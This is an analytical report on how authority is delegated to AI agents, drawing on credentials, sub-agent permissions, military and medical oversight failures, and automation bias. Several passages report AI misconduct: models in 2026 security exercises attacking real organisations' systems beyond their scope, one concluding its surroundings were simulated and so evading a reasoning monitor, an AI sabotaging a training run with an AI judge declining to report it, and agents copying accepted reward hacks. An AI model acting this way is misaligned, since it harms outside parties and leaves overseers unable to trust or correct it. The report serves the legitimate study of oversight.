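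A credential can state most of the terms of a delegation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital certificate that a human owner issues to one agent. The certificate states what the agent may do and during what period, and it is meant to be impossible to forge or transfer to another agent. The permission expires at the end of that period, and the owner can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. The proposal separates this temporary right to act from ownership, which ties the agent to the person responsible for it. This is useful because someone should still be responsible for an agent after all its permissions expire.

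An agent's permissions should depend on its task. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. In health care or critical infrastructure, an agent would get access only when needed and only for as long as the task lasts, with a person's approval where appropriate. Permissions would specify both the tool and the operations allowed, so an agent might be able to read certain rows of a database but not change them.

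Under the same proposal, an agent with a poor or short record would work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, and one with a good record would face fewer checks. Utah's prescription trial uses the same idea. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy tasks. A company that uses such records would have to check whether an agent earned its record on work similar to the task it is being given.

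Constraints can also let harmful actions through. In one of Clubic's examples, a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices without asking, as long as they are under $5,000. One month the supplier's bank details change. A spending control would let the payment through because it is still under the limit, but changed bank details are a common sign of fraud, and OpenAI wants the model to stop. In this case, the model's disposition protects the user where the constraint would not. Security engineers have long called the general problem the "confused deputy", meaning a program with valid credentials that an outsider tricks into misusing them.

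In another of the Spec's examples, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee waived by any means. The airline waives the fee only for bereaved passengers. The model must not invent a death in the family, even though no password or spending cap would stop it. It should tell the user that it failed and ask whether they want to pay.

Approval steps constrain an agent only if the person approving pays attention. OpenAI warned in a 2025 text that users could learn to confirm everything if an agent's scope is so narrow that it needs constant confirmation, and many users do stop checking each action. Logs don't stop an action as it happens, so their value depends on someone reading them and changing the rules afterwards.

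Baum and colleagues propose that this person revise the agent's rules after each inspection, including the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. They write that failures can occur in specifying the rules, translating them for the agent, getting it to comply, and inspecting the result. A payment cap helps with compliance but doesn't help a user who specified the wrong rules.

### One task, two agents

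Authority is easier to lose when one agent passes work to another. In an example from OpenAI's Spec, an employee asks an agent to book a business trip to London, with meetings near Canary Wharf. Before booking, the agent should confirm a $4,000 budget, a 24-hour deadline and the use of her saved travel account. Suppose she agrees, and her agent then asks a hotel-booking company's agent to find the room.

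The limits on a task can be lost when one agent hands it to another. The first agent might ask for "three nights near Canary Wharf" and leave out the budget, or it might share the login for the whole travel account, which would allow the second agent to book flights too. OpenAI's 2025 text requires sub-agents to work under the same scope as the agent that delegated to them. Tomašev and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which each agent may pass on only those of its permissions that the sub-task needs.

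The stricter rule seems clearly better. If a hotel agent and a flight agent each inherit the $4,000 budget, they can spend $8,000 between them without either one exceeding its limit. The first agent can prevent this by allotting $1,500 to one and $2,000 to the other. Tomašev and colleagues also want permissions that control which other permissions an agent may pass on. An agent that books travel well may be bad at judging whether to trust another agent, so it might need a third party to approve the transfer.

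The first agent may pass on the trip's budget but not its purpose. The employee needs to be free to change her plans, but she mentioned this only to the first agent, so the second picks a cheap room with no refunds, which meets the request it received. Organisation theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that this zone is wide in current AI models, which comply unless a request breaks a hard rule. In a longer chain, small misunderstandings can accumulate as each agent forwards the work without questioning it.

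Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a person. This would help with unclear requests, but if every agent in the chain asks about every doubt, the person who delegated the work gets much of it back. Asking also won't expose a dishonest client who splits a forbidden project into harmless-looking pieces and gives each to a different agent, since the harm may appear only when somebody combines the results.

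The hotel needs to know whose request it has received, because the booking comes from the second agent and the employee's certificate names her own agent. Unless the second agent has a credential linked to that certificate, the hotel can't tell a booking she authorised from one that an attacker inserted. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent return signed records with its work. The first agent would check the work the second did itself, and would also check that the second had verified the work of any agent it delegated to.

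Tomašev and colleagues assign liability one link at a time along the chain of delegation. If a subcontractor of the booking company makes a mistake, the employee's side has a claim against the booking company, which must then pursue the subcontractor. Ordinary contracting works this way, and it keeps a middleman from escaping liability by blaming its subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues also describe the agents themselves as accountable, which is harder to accept. They suggest that an agent put down a deposit that it can lose, but the money would belong to whoever runs the agent, so a person or a company must still be responsible for each link.

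Finally, suppose the London meeting falls through at noon and the employee tells her agent to stop. It does, but the second agent still has its instructions and a valid credential, and may book the room at 12:05. OpenAI's text requires sub-agents to respect a stop request. This again relies on a disposition, and the second agent may run on another company's model that nobody trained to follow OpenAI's text. Tomašev and colleagues propose a constraint, an automatic circuit breaker that invalidates credentials along the whole chain when an agent's behaviour looks suspicious. The employee would need the same mechanism to work when she simply changes her mind. Even then, invalidating credentials can't recover a non-refundable booking made at 11:59, and if the message to stop never arrives, the only protection is an expiry time.

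### What authority the models had in the 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September it added a fourth incident in a longer assessment of what had gone wrong. That assessment is Anthropic's account of its own models, though the company has agreed to an outside investigation by METR, an independent evaluator.

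All four incidents happened in exercises that ask a model to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information, so the models had permission to attack something. The testers did not state in the prompts which systems belonged to the exercise. They also told the models that they had no internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. The testers were relying on this supposed isolation to limit the attacks, and their assurance about it gave the models a reason to treat whatever they reached as part of the test.

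The models filled the gap in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched that of the fictional target. It continued the attack in all four of its runs. A matching name and an open connection are very informal evidence of permission, and the model almost never tested its assumption. When researchers replayed parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often.

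Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it from there. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, piece by piece and without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Making the evidence clearer within the original run barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

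An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and immediately stopped attacking. Stopping looks like the right response, but it may have been luck, because the model usually carried on attacking when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to quit. A human trainee could have walked out, but the testers had given the model no way to hand the task back. It then looked for another route and attacked a stranger's machine. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning. When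 Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it called the machine a purpose-built target 79% of the time and a real machine within the exercise 21% of the time.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had arguably been reasonable to believe what the prompt told them. In September, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed and found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. The later interpretation is more convincing because it rests on experiments as well as the models' own statements.

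Anthropic thought in July that clearly stating the limits would probably have prevented the attacks, and the experiment with Opus 4.7 supports that. But Anthropic has since built tests that include a task the model cannot solve within the stated scope, and Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to act against parties outside that scope. In a simulated version of the exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

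Even when an organisation deliberately gives an AI agent access to a system, it may not have authorised everything the agent can do with that access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute intentionally connected Mythos 5 to the internet, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

OpenAI's Spec addresses this kind of confusion with a rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. Under this rule, a model in Anthropic's exercises should have been careful with anything beyond its target. But OpenAI's own models entered Hugging Face months after a version of the rule was already in the 2025 text. If the Anthropic exercises had been properly cut off from the internet, the models' mistaken ideas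 about their authority would have done no harm outside the exercises.

Outside controls can also fail if they depend on the model's own account. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour seen in these incidents. Another set of monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's conclusion that everything was simulated.

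### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code

The Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 keeps developers accountable for AI-written code. It avoids some of these problems by giving AI no authority over the finished product, much as OpenAI's Spec gives no authority to a web page. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) quotes a further clause stating that the use of such code "does not absolve the developer or the government of responsibility". Naming the government matters because a rule that named only developers would let their superiors set impossible deadlines and blame the developers for the results.

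The instruction also creates evidence for anyone investigating a failure. Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. MeriTalk reports that, for the department's proprietary software, teams may use only AI services that have passed its formal cybersecurity approval, and suppliers must let designated officials audit and monitor the use of those services. Each part of the department must set performance benchmarks for its AI tools and monitor them continuously once they are running, whereas the 2021 memo only encouraged monitoring.

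These rules fit code that a developer can read before it goes into use. They fit less well when an agent also runs commands, installs software and changes files as it writes the code, because it may do damage before there is finished code to review. The developer then needs to limit the agent's access as well as inspect its output. Baum and colleagues argue that setting such limits in advance and inspecting the records later can count as human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Pentagon's rule, where it applies, is stricter because it requires a person to approve every safety-critical change. A developer who receives hundreds of such changes a day is fully accountable for all of them, whether or not she has time to read them.

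## Why trust replaces the formal chain of command

A developer who has to approve hundreds of AI-written changes a day will sooner or later approve some of them unread. The rules still require her approval, but the AI now decides what goes into the software. Something similar happens between people, and economists and sociologists explained much of it long before anyone delegated work to AI agents.

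### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole argue in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) that real authority, or effective control over a decision, depends on who has the information. Suppose a hospital director must approve the purchase of a scanner. Her chief radiologist has compared six models and recommends one. She can refuse, but she knows so little about scanners that choosing another model would be a guess, and a bad guess could be expensive. If she believes he wants roughly what the hospital needs, she does best to approve his choice, which gives him real authority over the purchase even though she has formal authority.

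The director isn't negligent in deferring to the radiologist, because he would have less reason to spend his evenings comparing scanners if he expected her to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole describe this as a trade-off, in which giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control. They list overload, urgency, lenient rules and reputation among the things that affect how much real authority subordinates have. All four are familiar to someone supervising AI agents, who has more output than she can read, little time, a button that approves everything, and an agent that has done well so far.

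Approving without information is reasonable only if the subordinate's aims are close to the superior's. The director has worked with the radiologist for years and can judge that fairly well, but the developer has much less evidence about an AI agent's aims.

### When checking stops paying

An example with invented numbers shows how a careful supervisor can end up checking nothing. An AI agent prepares payments to suppliers, and a supervisor can check each one before it goes out. Each check costs 20 in working time and has a 50% chance of catching an error if there is one. An error that gets through costs 10,000. If a share *p* of the payments contain an error, each check prevents an expected loss of *p* × ½ × 10,000, or 5,000*p*. Checking is therefore worth the cost only if 5,000*p* is more than 20, so more than 0.4% of payments, or one in 250, must contain an error.

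The supervisor can estimate the agent's error rate from its record. Statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error. After 750 clean payments the bound is 0.4%, because an agent with that error rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.996 to the power of 750) of making 750 payments in a row without an error. Even on this cautious estimate, another check costs more than it saves, so she stops checking.

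Now suppose she bears only a tenth of the harm from an error, perhaps through a smaller bonus, but the full cost of checking. A check is then worth 500*p* to her, and she stops checking after 75 clean payments. Her employer would want her to continue for ten times as long.

| Cost of an undetected error to the person checking | Checking pays above an error rate of | Checking stops after |
|---|---|---|
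| 10,000 | 0.4% | 750 clean cases |
| 1,000 (a tenth of the harm) | 4% | 75 clean cases |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0004% | 750,000 clean cases |

The last row is closer to the case of a weapon or a passenger aircraft. No crew will ever see 750,000 engagements without an error, so a good record alone can't justify leaving those decisions unchecked.

The calculation also assumes that the 750 payments contained no errors. If the supervisor's checks found none but miss half of all errors, the upper bound doubles, and she needs 1,500 payments to get the original bound. This is easy to forget because a missed error looks like a correct payment until a supplier complains.

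A clean record is most misleading when conditions change. The rule of three is valid only if the next payment comes from the same process as the last 750. If a software update raises the error rate to 2%, the next 1,000 payments will contain about 20 errors and cost the company 200,000. Checking them all would have cost 20,000 and saved about 100,000. The supervisor can't see the change in the old record and has stopped the checks that would have revealed it. The record is also misleading if the software stays the same but the work changes, since 750 domestic invoices are poor evidence about the first foreign one.

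### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The United States and its allies had been keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the area since 1991 to protect the Kurds. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser.

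The military had many safeguards on paper. The Los Angeles Times article *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster* lists a meeting between pilots the day before a mission, four means of radio communication and, as a last resort, a look at the other aircraft. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the GAO, the congressional watchdog, describes several more. Fighters were to search the zone with radar before any other aircraft entered it. The crew of an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, was to control friendly aircraft and identify unknown ones. Pilots who intercepted an unidentified aircraft had to report to the airborne command element, an officer aboard the AWACS who acted for the ground-based director of operations and could call off an attack.

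Most of these safeguards failed that morning. The Black Hawks were already in the zone when the F-15s arrived to search it. The daily schedule listed the helicopters' flights "as required", without times, because their plans changed often, and the fighter pilots did not know the helicopters were there. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency, so they could not hear the fighters. The helicopters were also using the wrong electronic identification code. GAO found that the F-15s should still have received a reply in some settings, and nobody has explained why they didn't.

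The AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawks had flown into the zone. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts, but nobody on the AWACS told them that friendly helicopters were nearby. Each pilot then made one pass, probably too fast and too far away to see the markings. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. His wingman could not identify them but did not say so when asked. The lead pilot shot down one helicopter and directed the wingman to shoot down the other. The wingman commanded their squadron, so the senior officer was relying on his junior's identification.

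The officer who could have stopped the pilots was listening, but he testified that he was worried about an Iraqi trap and had no idea that they would act so quickly. They had not reported to him as the order required. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had ignored an officer in the same post who repeatedly told them to "knock off" an intercept, and the director of operations had responded by telling the squadron's representative that this officer's word was final. Yet the formal chain of command had become so unclear that a man who had recently commanded the whole air component told investigators, wrongly according to GAO, that the post carried no decision-making authority.

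Scott Snook, who wrote a book on the shootdown, attributes it to practical drift, the gradual movement of everyday practice away from written procedure. As the U.S. Army's *Practical drift and logistics policy* summarises his account, the original order had clear provisions to prevent friendly fire, but units rotated in and out, made dozens of practical local adjustments, and gradually stopped following it. For example, listing flights "as required" solved a real problem for the helicopter crews and did no harm as long as no fighter came across them. When the two groups met, each was depending on coordination that no longer existed.

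Snook also argues that having so many watchers did not necessarily make the operation safer. The contents list of his book, on the bookseller Fishpond's site, includes the heading "When Everyone's Responsible No One Is". The pilots could assume that the AWACS crew would speak up about any friendly aircraft, and the officer listening could assume that the pilots would ask him before firing.

Practical drift explains the helicopters' situation better than it explains the F-15 pilots' haste. The pilots had read the order that told them to report, and officials told GAO that the knock-off incident was well known among fighter crews. The officials also described poor discipline among the F-15 pilots and an intense rivalry with F-16 pilots. They saw no need for the pilots to hurry, because the helicopters threatened nobody. An Air Force task force of more than 120 people blamed two individual failures,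 the AWACS crew's silence and the pilots' misidentification. These explanations are compatible with Snook's, since an ordinary mistake does much more damage once the arrangements for catching it have decayed.

Military commands investigated 14 officers. The Air Force tried only one, the AWACS senior director, who supervised the controllers, and the court-martial acquitted him. Both pilots received letters of reprimand. The task force's commander received a milder letter and lost his command. The Air Force chief of staff later barred the pilots from flying duties for three years and three AWACS crew members from controlling aircraft for at least as long. Within a day of the shootdown, commanders had added the helicopters' flight times to the daily schedule, which they could have done at any point in the previous three years.

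The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, the normalisation of deviance, in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers kept finding damaged seals in the booster rockets after flights. Because the shuttle returned safely each time, NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, until a launch on an unusually cold morning in 1986 killed seven astronauts. NASA had accepted the damage in its formal reviews, which shows that an organisation can drift into danger even while its staff follow procedure. It also made the same mistake as the supervisor in the payments example, by applying a record from warmer launches to a much colder one.

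### Where informal trust works

Armies rely on this kind of trust in mission command, which leaves subordinates to choose their own method, as Grant left Sherman. Mark McCallum, writing in 2019 for The Forge, an Australian defence site, traces the practice to the reforms Prussia made after Napoleon defeated it. Mission command is useful because orders go out of date. A lieutenant who finds a bridge undefended should cross it, even if her orders assumed a battle there and her radio has failed. According to Australian doctrine, this requires a high level of mutual trust, which only intensive and realistic training can produce.

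McCallum adds that formal systems create most of this trust. A colonel can rely on a captain she met yesterday because she knows how the army recruited him, which exams he passed and how recently he was tested. Under mission command, much of the checking therefore happens earlier. Commanders who copied its informality without the years of training and testing would be trusting people for no good reason.

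Aircraft carriers are the best-known case for separating authority from rank. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied American carriers, where young crews with high turnover launch and land jets on a crowded deck and have remarkably few serious accidents. Researchers call such places high-reliability organisations. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck is allowed and expected to halt operations on seeing a danger, without asking first.

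Informal authority on a carrier deck is often the authority to stop operations, whereas the F-15 pilots acted as if they were free to shoot. An unnecessary halt usually delays work by a few minutes, so a navy can safely let everyone call one. The deck crew also work within sight of one another and can correct bad habits the same day. The helicopters and fighters over Iraq belonged to different services, flew from different bases and used different radio frequencies, so a bad habit in one group could go unnoticed by the other.

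The carrier study is weaker evidence that informality causes safety, because the researchers chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with equally informal ones that had accidents. It still gives good reason to doubt that sending every decision back up the hierarchy would cure drift. An admiral who had to approve each landing would know less than the deck crew and take longer to decide.

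### What a machine subordinate lacks

People who trust a colleague also rely on the institutions around that colleague. A captain who abuses his discretion may lose his career or go to prison, and he knows this before he acts. DeBardeleben argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) that an AI system has no such stake. It has no job or professional standing to lose, so the consequences of its actions fall on the people and organisations around it. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off afterwards, but this is a repair and does not deter the system when it chooses. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

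One of DeBardeleben's examples is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could make the program finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or switching off the diagnostic that shows something is wrong with the physics. A scientist might be tempted to do the same, but she would know that colleagues could find out. The agent might predict the consequences as well as she does, but it would not bear them, so only its training and the limits around it could stop it from taking the shortcut.

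One objection is that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either. We hold the airline and the manufacturer accountable, and that seems to work. DeBardeleben accepts most of this, but points out that liability comes after the harm. Fear of a lawsuit prevents the shortcut only if it leads the company to set up permissions, approvals and logs before the agent acts.

The asymmetry matters more for some failures than for others. Fear of punishment discourages people from doing what they know to be wrong, but it does much less to prevent honest mistakes. The F-15 pilots had careers and consciences to protect, and they fired anyway because they were sure of what they had seen. Removing the asymmetry by giving AI systems something to lose would also be risky. DeBardeleben warns that a system that cared about its own future might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority.

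An agent's track record is also a weaker basis for trust than a colleague's. A colleague with ten years of good work remains the same person, but a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight and keep the name, so that the old record describes a different system. McCallum suggests treating machines that keep learning like aircrew, who must qualify and then pass regular tests to stay qualified.

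A second opinion from an AI may also be a weaker check than one from a person. DeBardeleben cites simulations by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report this because it shared the objection. Human reviewers can share a prejudice too, but this is much more likely when an organisation uses the same model to do the work and to review it.

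Machines are easier to trust than people in one respect, because they can be tested far more. Engineers can run some software through 750,000 realistic exercises and keep a full record of each, which nobody could do with a captain. If the tests resemble the real work, a company could know far more about its agent's error rate than any commander knows about a subordinate's. That condition is hard to meet, since the cases that matter most are often the ones nobody thought to test.

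### How users come to approve automatically

Some engineers already expect to give autonomous systems more authority as the systems' track records grow. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and telecommunications. A consultant on underwater vehicles said that people must be in the loop at the start, but that with growing confidence his industry could "incrementally release the human". Three others expected people to make a similar move from approving actions to watching them, though one of the three said that he did not trust AI at all and relied on the checks around it. The sample is small and the researchers chose it for variety, so it is evidence of how some experienced engineers think but not of how many agree.

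The same consultant described a trial that went wrong. An underwater vehicle worth $5 million had a good record, and engineers gave it more autonomy than it had when it built that record, without repeating its controlled tests. During the trial it went off course after the third obstacle, and a fail-safe stopped it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provides better numbers. At the time, it asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

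Anthropic infers that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous step. Users who approve every action can refuse one without interrupting, so those who switch to automatic approval will interrupt more even if they pay less attention. People also interrupted for reasons unrelated to risk, such as the agent being slow. The experienced group leaves out everyone who gave up on the product, including some who may have trusted it least.

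Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is less encouraging about approvals. It reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. They seem willing to say no when a question is large enough to be worth reading, which is a reason to ask them fewer and bigger questions.

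Most of the 97% were probably safe commands, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones got through. To find out, Anthropic had an outside firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. When checks are this weak, it is rational to stop checking sooner. The supervisor in the payments example would find checking worthwhile only if the error rate were above about 1.5%, and could stop after roughly 200 clean payments.

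The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so real users might do better. Anthropic also published these figures to defend a new default, in which an automated classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. If it performs as well in ordinary use, it is a much better check than a tired person, though the user now trusts two machines and reads even less. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

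### Agents that learn from an accepted cheat

AI agents that read one another's work can pick up habits from it, much as new pilots learn a squadron's habits from other pilots as well as from the rule book. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests and required the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents that cheated wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

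When agents of one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, where an automatic check had labelled every program that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The written rule against cheating had not changed, and under OpenAI's ranking of instructions, a file of other agents' work has no authority by default. Most of the agents who saw an accepted cheat still followed that example instead of the rule.

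Acceptance explains part of this. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they were told in a single sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68. But the cheats also gave agents a method that worked when every honest attempt failed, which would explain why rejection helped so little. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

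Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been marked as accepted. When an honest agent told the team about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still copied a cheat that had no label. If the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% copied it despite the same warning. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheating agent reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

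The finding may not apply to every model or kind of work. Vaid used one model for most of the experiments, planted the first cheat in most of them, and tested only programming problems with an impossible test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so copying isn't inevitable. The habit also faded when agents changed. When the same agents went straight on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rule, against 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Rotating the units in Iraq helped wear away the original order, but rotating agents may help preserve it, since a fresh agent starts with the written rule and without its predecessor's habits.

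### Expiry dates and audits

When a delegation has an expiry date, somebody must decide again whether to grant it. But the manager who renews it usually knows less than the team asking for renewal, so Aghion and Tirole's argument suggests she will approve it. Renewal is a much more useful check if it requires new evidence, such as another run of fully checked cases.

It also helps to end the permission when the system or its task changes, without waiting for a set end date. Suppose again that an update raises the error rate on payments to 2%, and that each check misses half the errors. If the supervisor goes back to checking every payment after the update, she will find an error after about 100 payments on average, about two of them wrong. If she checks only one payment in 20 at random, she will find one after about 2,000 payments, about 40 of them wrong. Random checks take little work and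 can reveal changes that nobody announced, but they are slow when each check misses so many errors.

Auditors can find drift that expiry dates miss if they watch what people do on an ordinary day. Asking whether people have read the rules isn't enough, since the F-15 pilots had read theirs. McCallum distinguishes compliance, where local procedures agree with higher orders, from conformance, where people follow the procedures. An auditor in Iraq who compared the order with a day's flying could have noticed that the fighter pilots had no times for the helicopter flights and that the two groups were using different radio frequencies.

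When practice and procedure differ, sometimes the procedure should change. The helicopter crews had good reasons for flexible schedules, and publishing each day's times served them better than a ban would have. If managers keep a rule that nobody can follow, staff will learn to ignore other rules as well. Responses to audits should also be in writing. The director of operations noticed the problem with the F-15 pilots a week before the shootdown, but he dealt with it orally, and the accident board never learned of his directive.

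For AI agents, DeBardeleben proposes audits that examine a long series of actions, because each step can look reasonable while an agent's access slowly grows and its records get thinner. The auditor should have different information from the agent and preferably run on a different model. Vaid's results suggest acting earlier, by accepting an agent's work only after it passes tests the agent couldn't see. This would help only if the tests are sound, but it would stop many bad examples from becoming precedents, which seems much easier than reversing them later.

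The arithmetic of the payments example also applies to auditing. After the auditors have found nothing for several years, someone will propose cutting their budget, and the record will seem to support the cut.

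## How often human supervisors catch a machine's errors

The payments example assumed that a supervisor catches half of the errors that reach her. Experiments with students, pilots, doctors and cadets suggest that people often catch fewer, though the rate varies widely with the kind of error and the person checking.

Suppose a radiologist signs reports that an AI system has drafted from chest X-rays. If the system misses a tumour and she doesn't check the X-ray herself, she makes an error of omission. If it marks a harmless shadow as a tumour and she orders a biopsy, she makes an error of commission. Psychologists count both as automation bias. She can also overrule the system when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion, at least when distrust of the system is her reason. Reducing one of these errors can increase another, since a radiologist who learns to doubt every alert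 will order fewer needless biopsies but may dismiss a real tumour.

### Missing what the machine misses

People watch a machine less closely when it performs consistently. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this with 40 people who flew a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some people, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures.

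Divided attention seems to explain much of this. People whose only task was monitoring detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Most supervisors have other work to do, so the worse result is probably closer to what happens in practice.

Linda Skitka and two colleagues measured how many more events people miss when they have an automated aid. They published the experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simulation with 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err but that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while students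 without it missed 3%.

The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. Many still left the monitoring to it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors. Telling supervisors how often a system fails is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them catch its errors.

### Following wrong advice

On six other occasions the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it 65% of the time. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar result with pilots on a simulated flight. The cockpit display showed a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire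 that the message alone would not justify doing so.

Even so, Skitka's students did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. With the aid, they made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, students would have done better without the aid only if it had failed in more than about one event in five. This comparison counts every error equally, which is reasonable for gauges in a simulator but not for a weapon, where handling more tracks correctly does not make up for occasionally shooting down an airliner.

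Doctors can be as easy to mislead as students using a simulator, even though they know their task much better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

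*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a 2025 experiment on false alarms. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI findings, and some findings marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) where there was none.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Same scans rated clear, false AI finding |
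|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. The most experienced readers of brain scans were no more likely to see an aneurysm when the AI falsely marked one, but each group contributed only 30 of these readings, so this is weak evidence that the AI's errors don't affect experts. Even very experienced radiologists misread most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The mammogram figures compare accuracy with wrong suggestions to accuracy with right ones, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from losing good advice. The simulated product was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, which is probably more than a hospital would tolerate.

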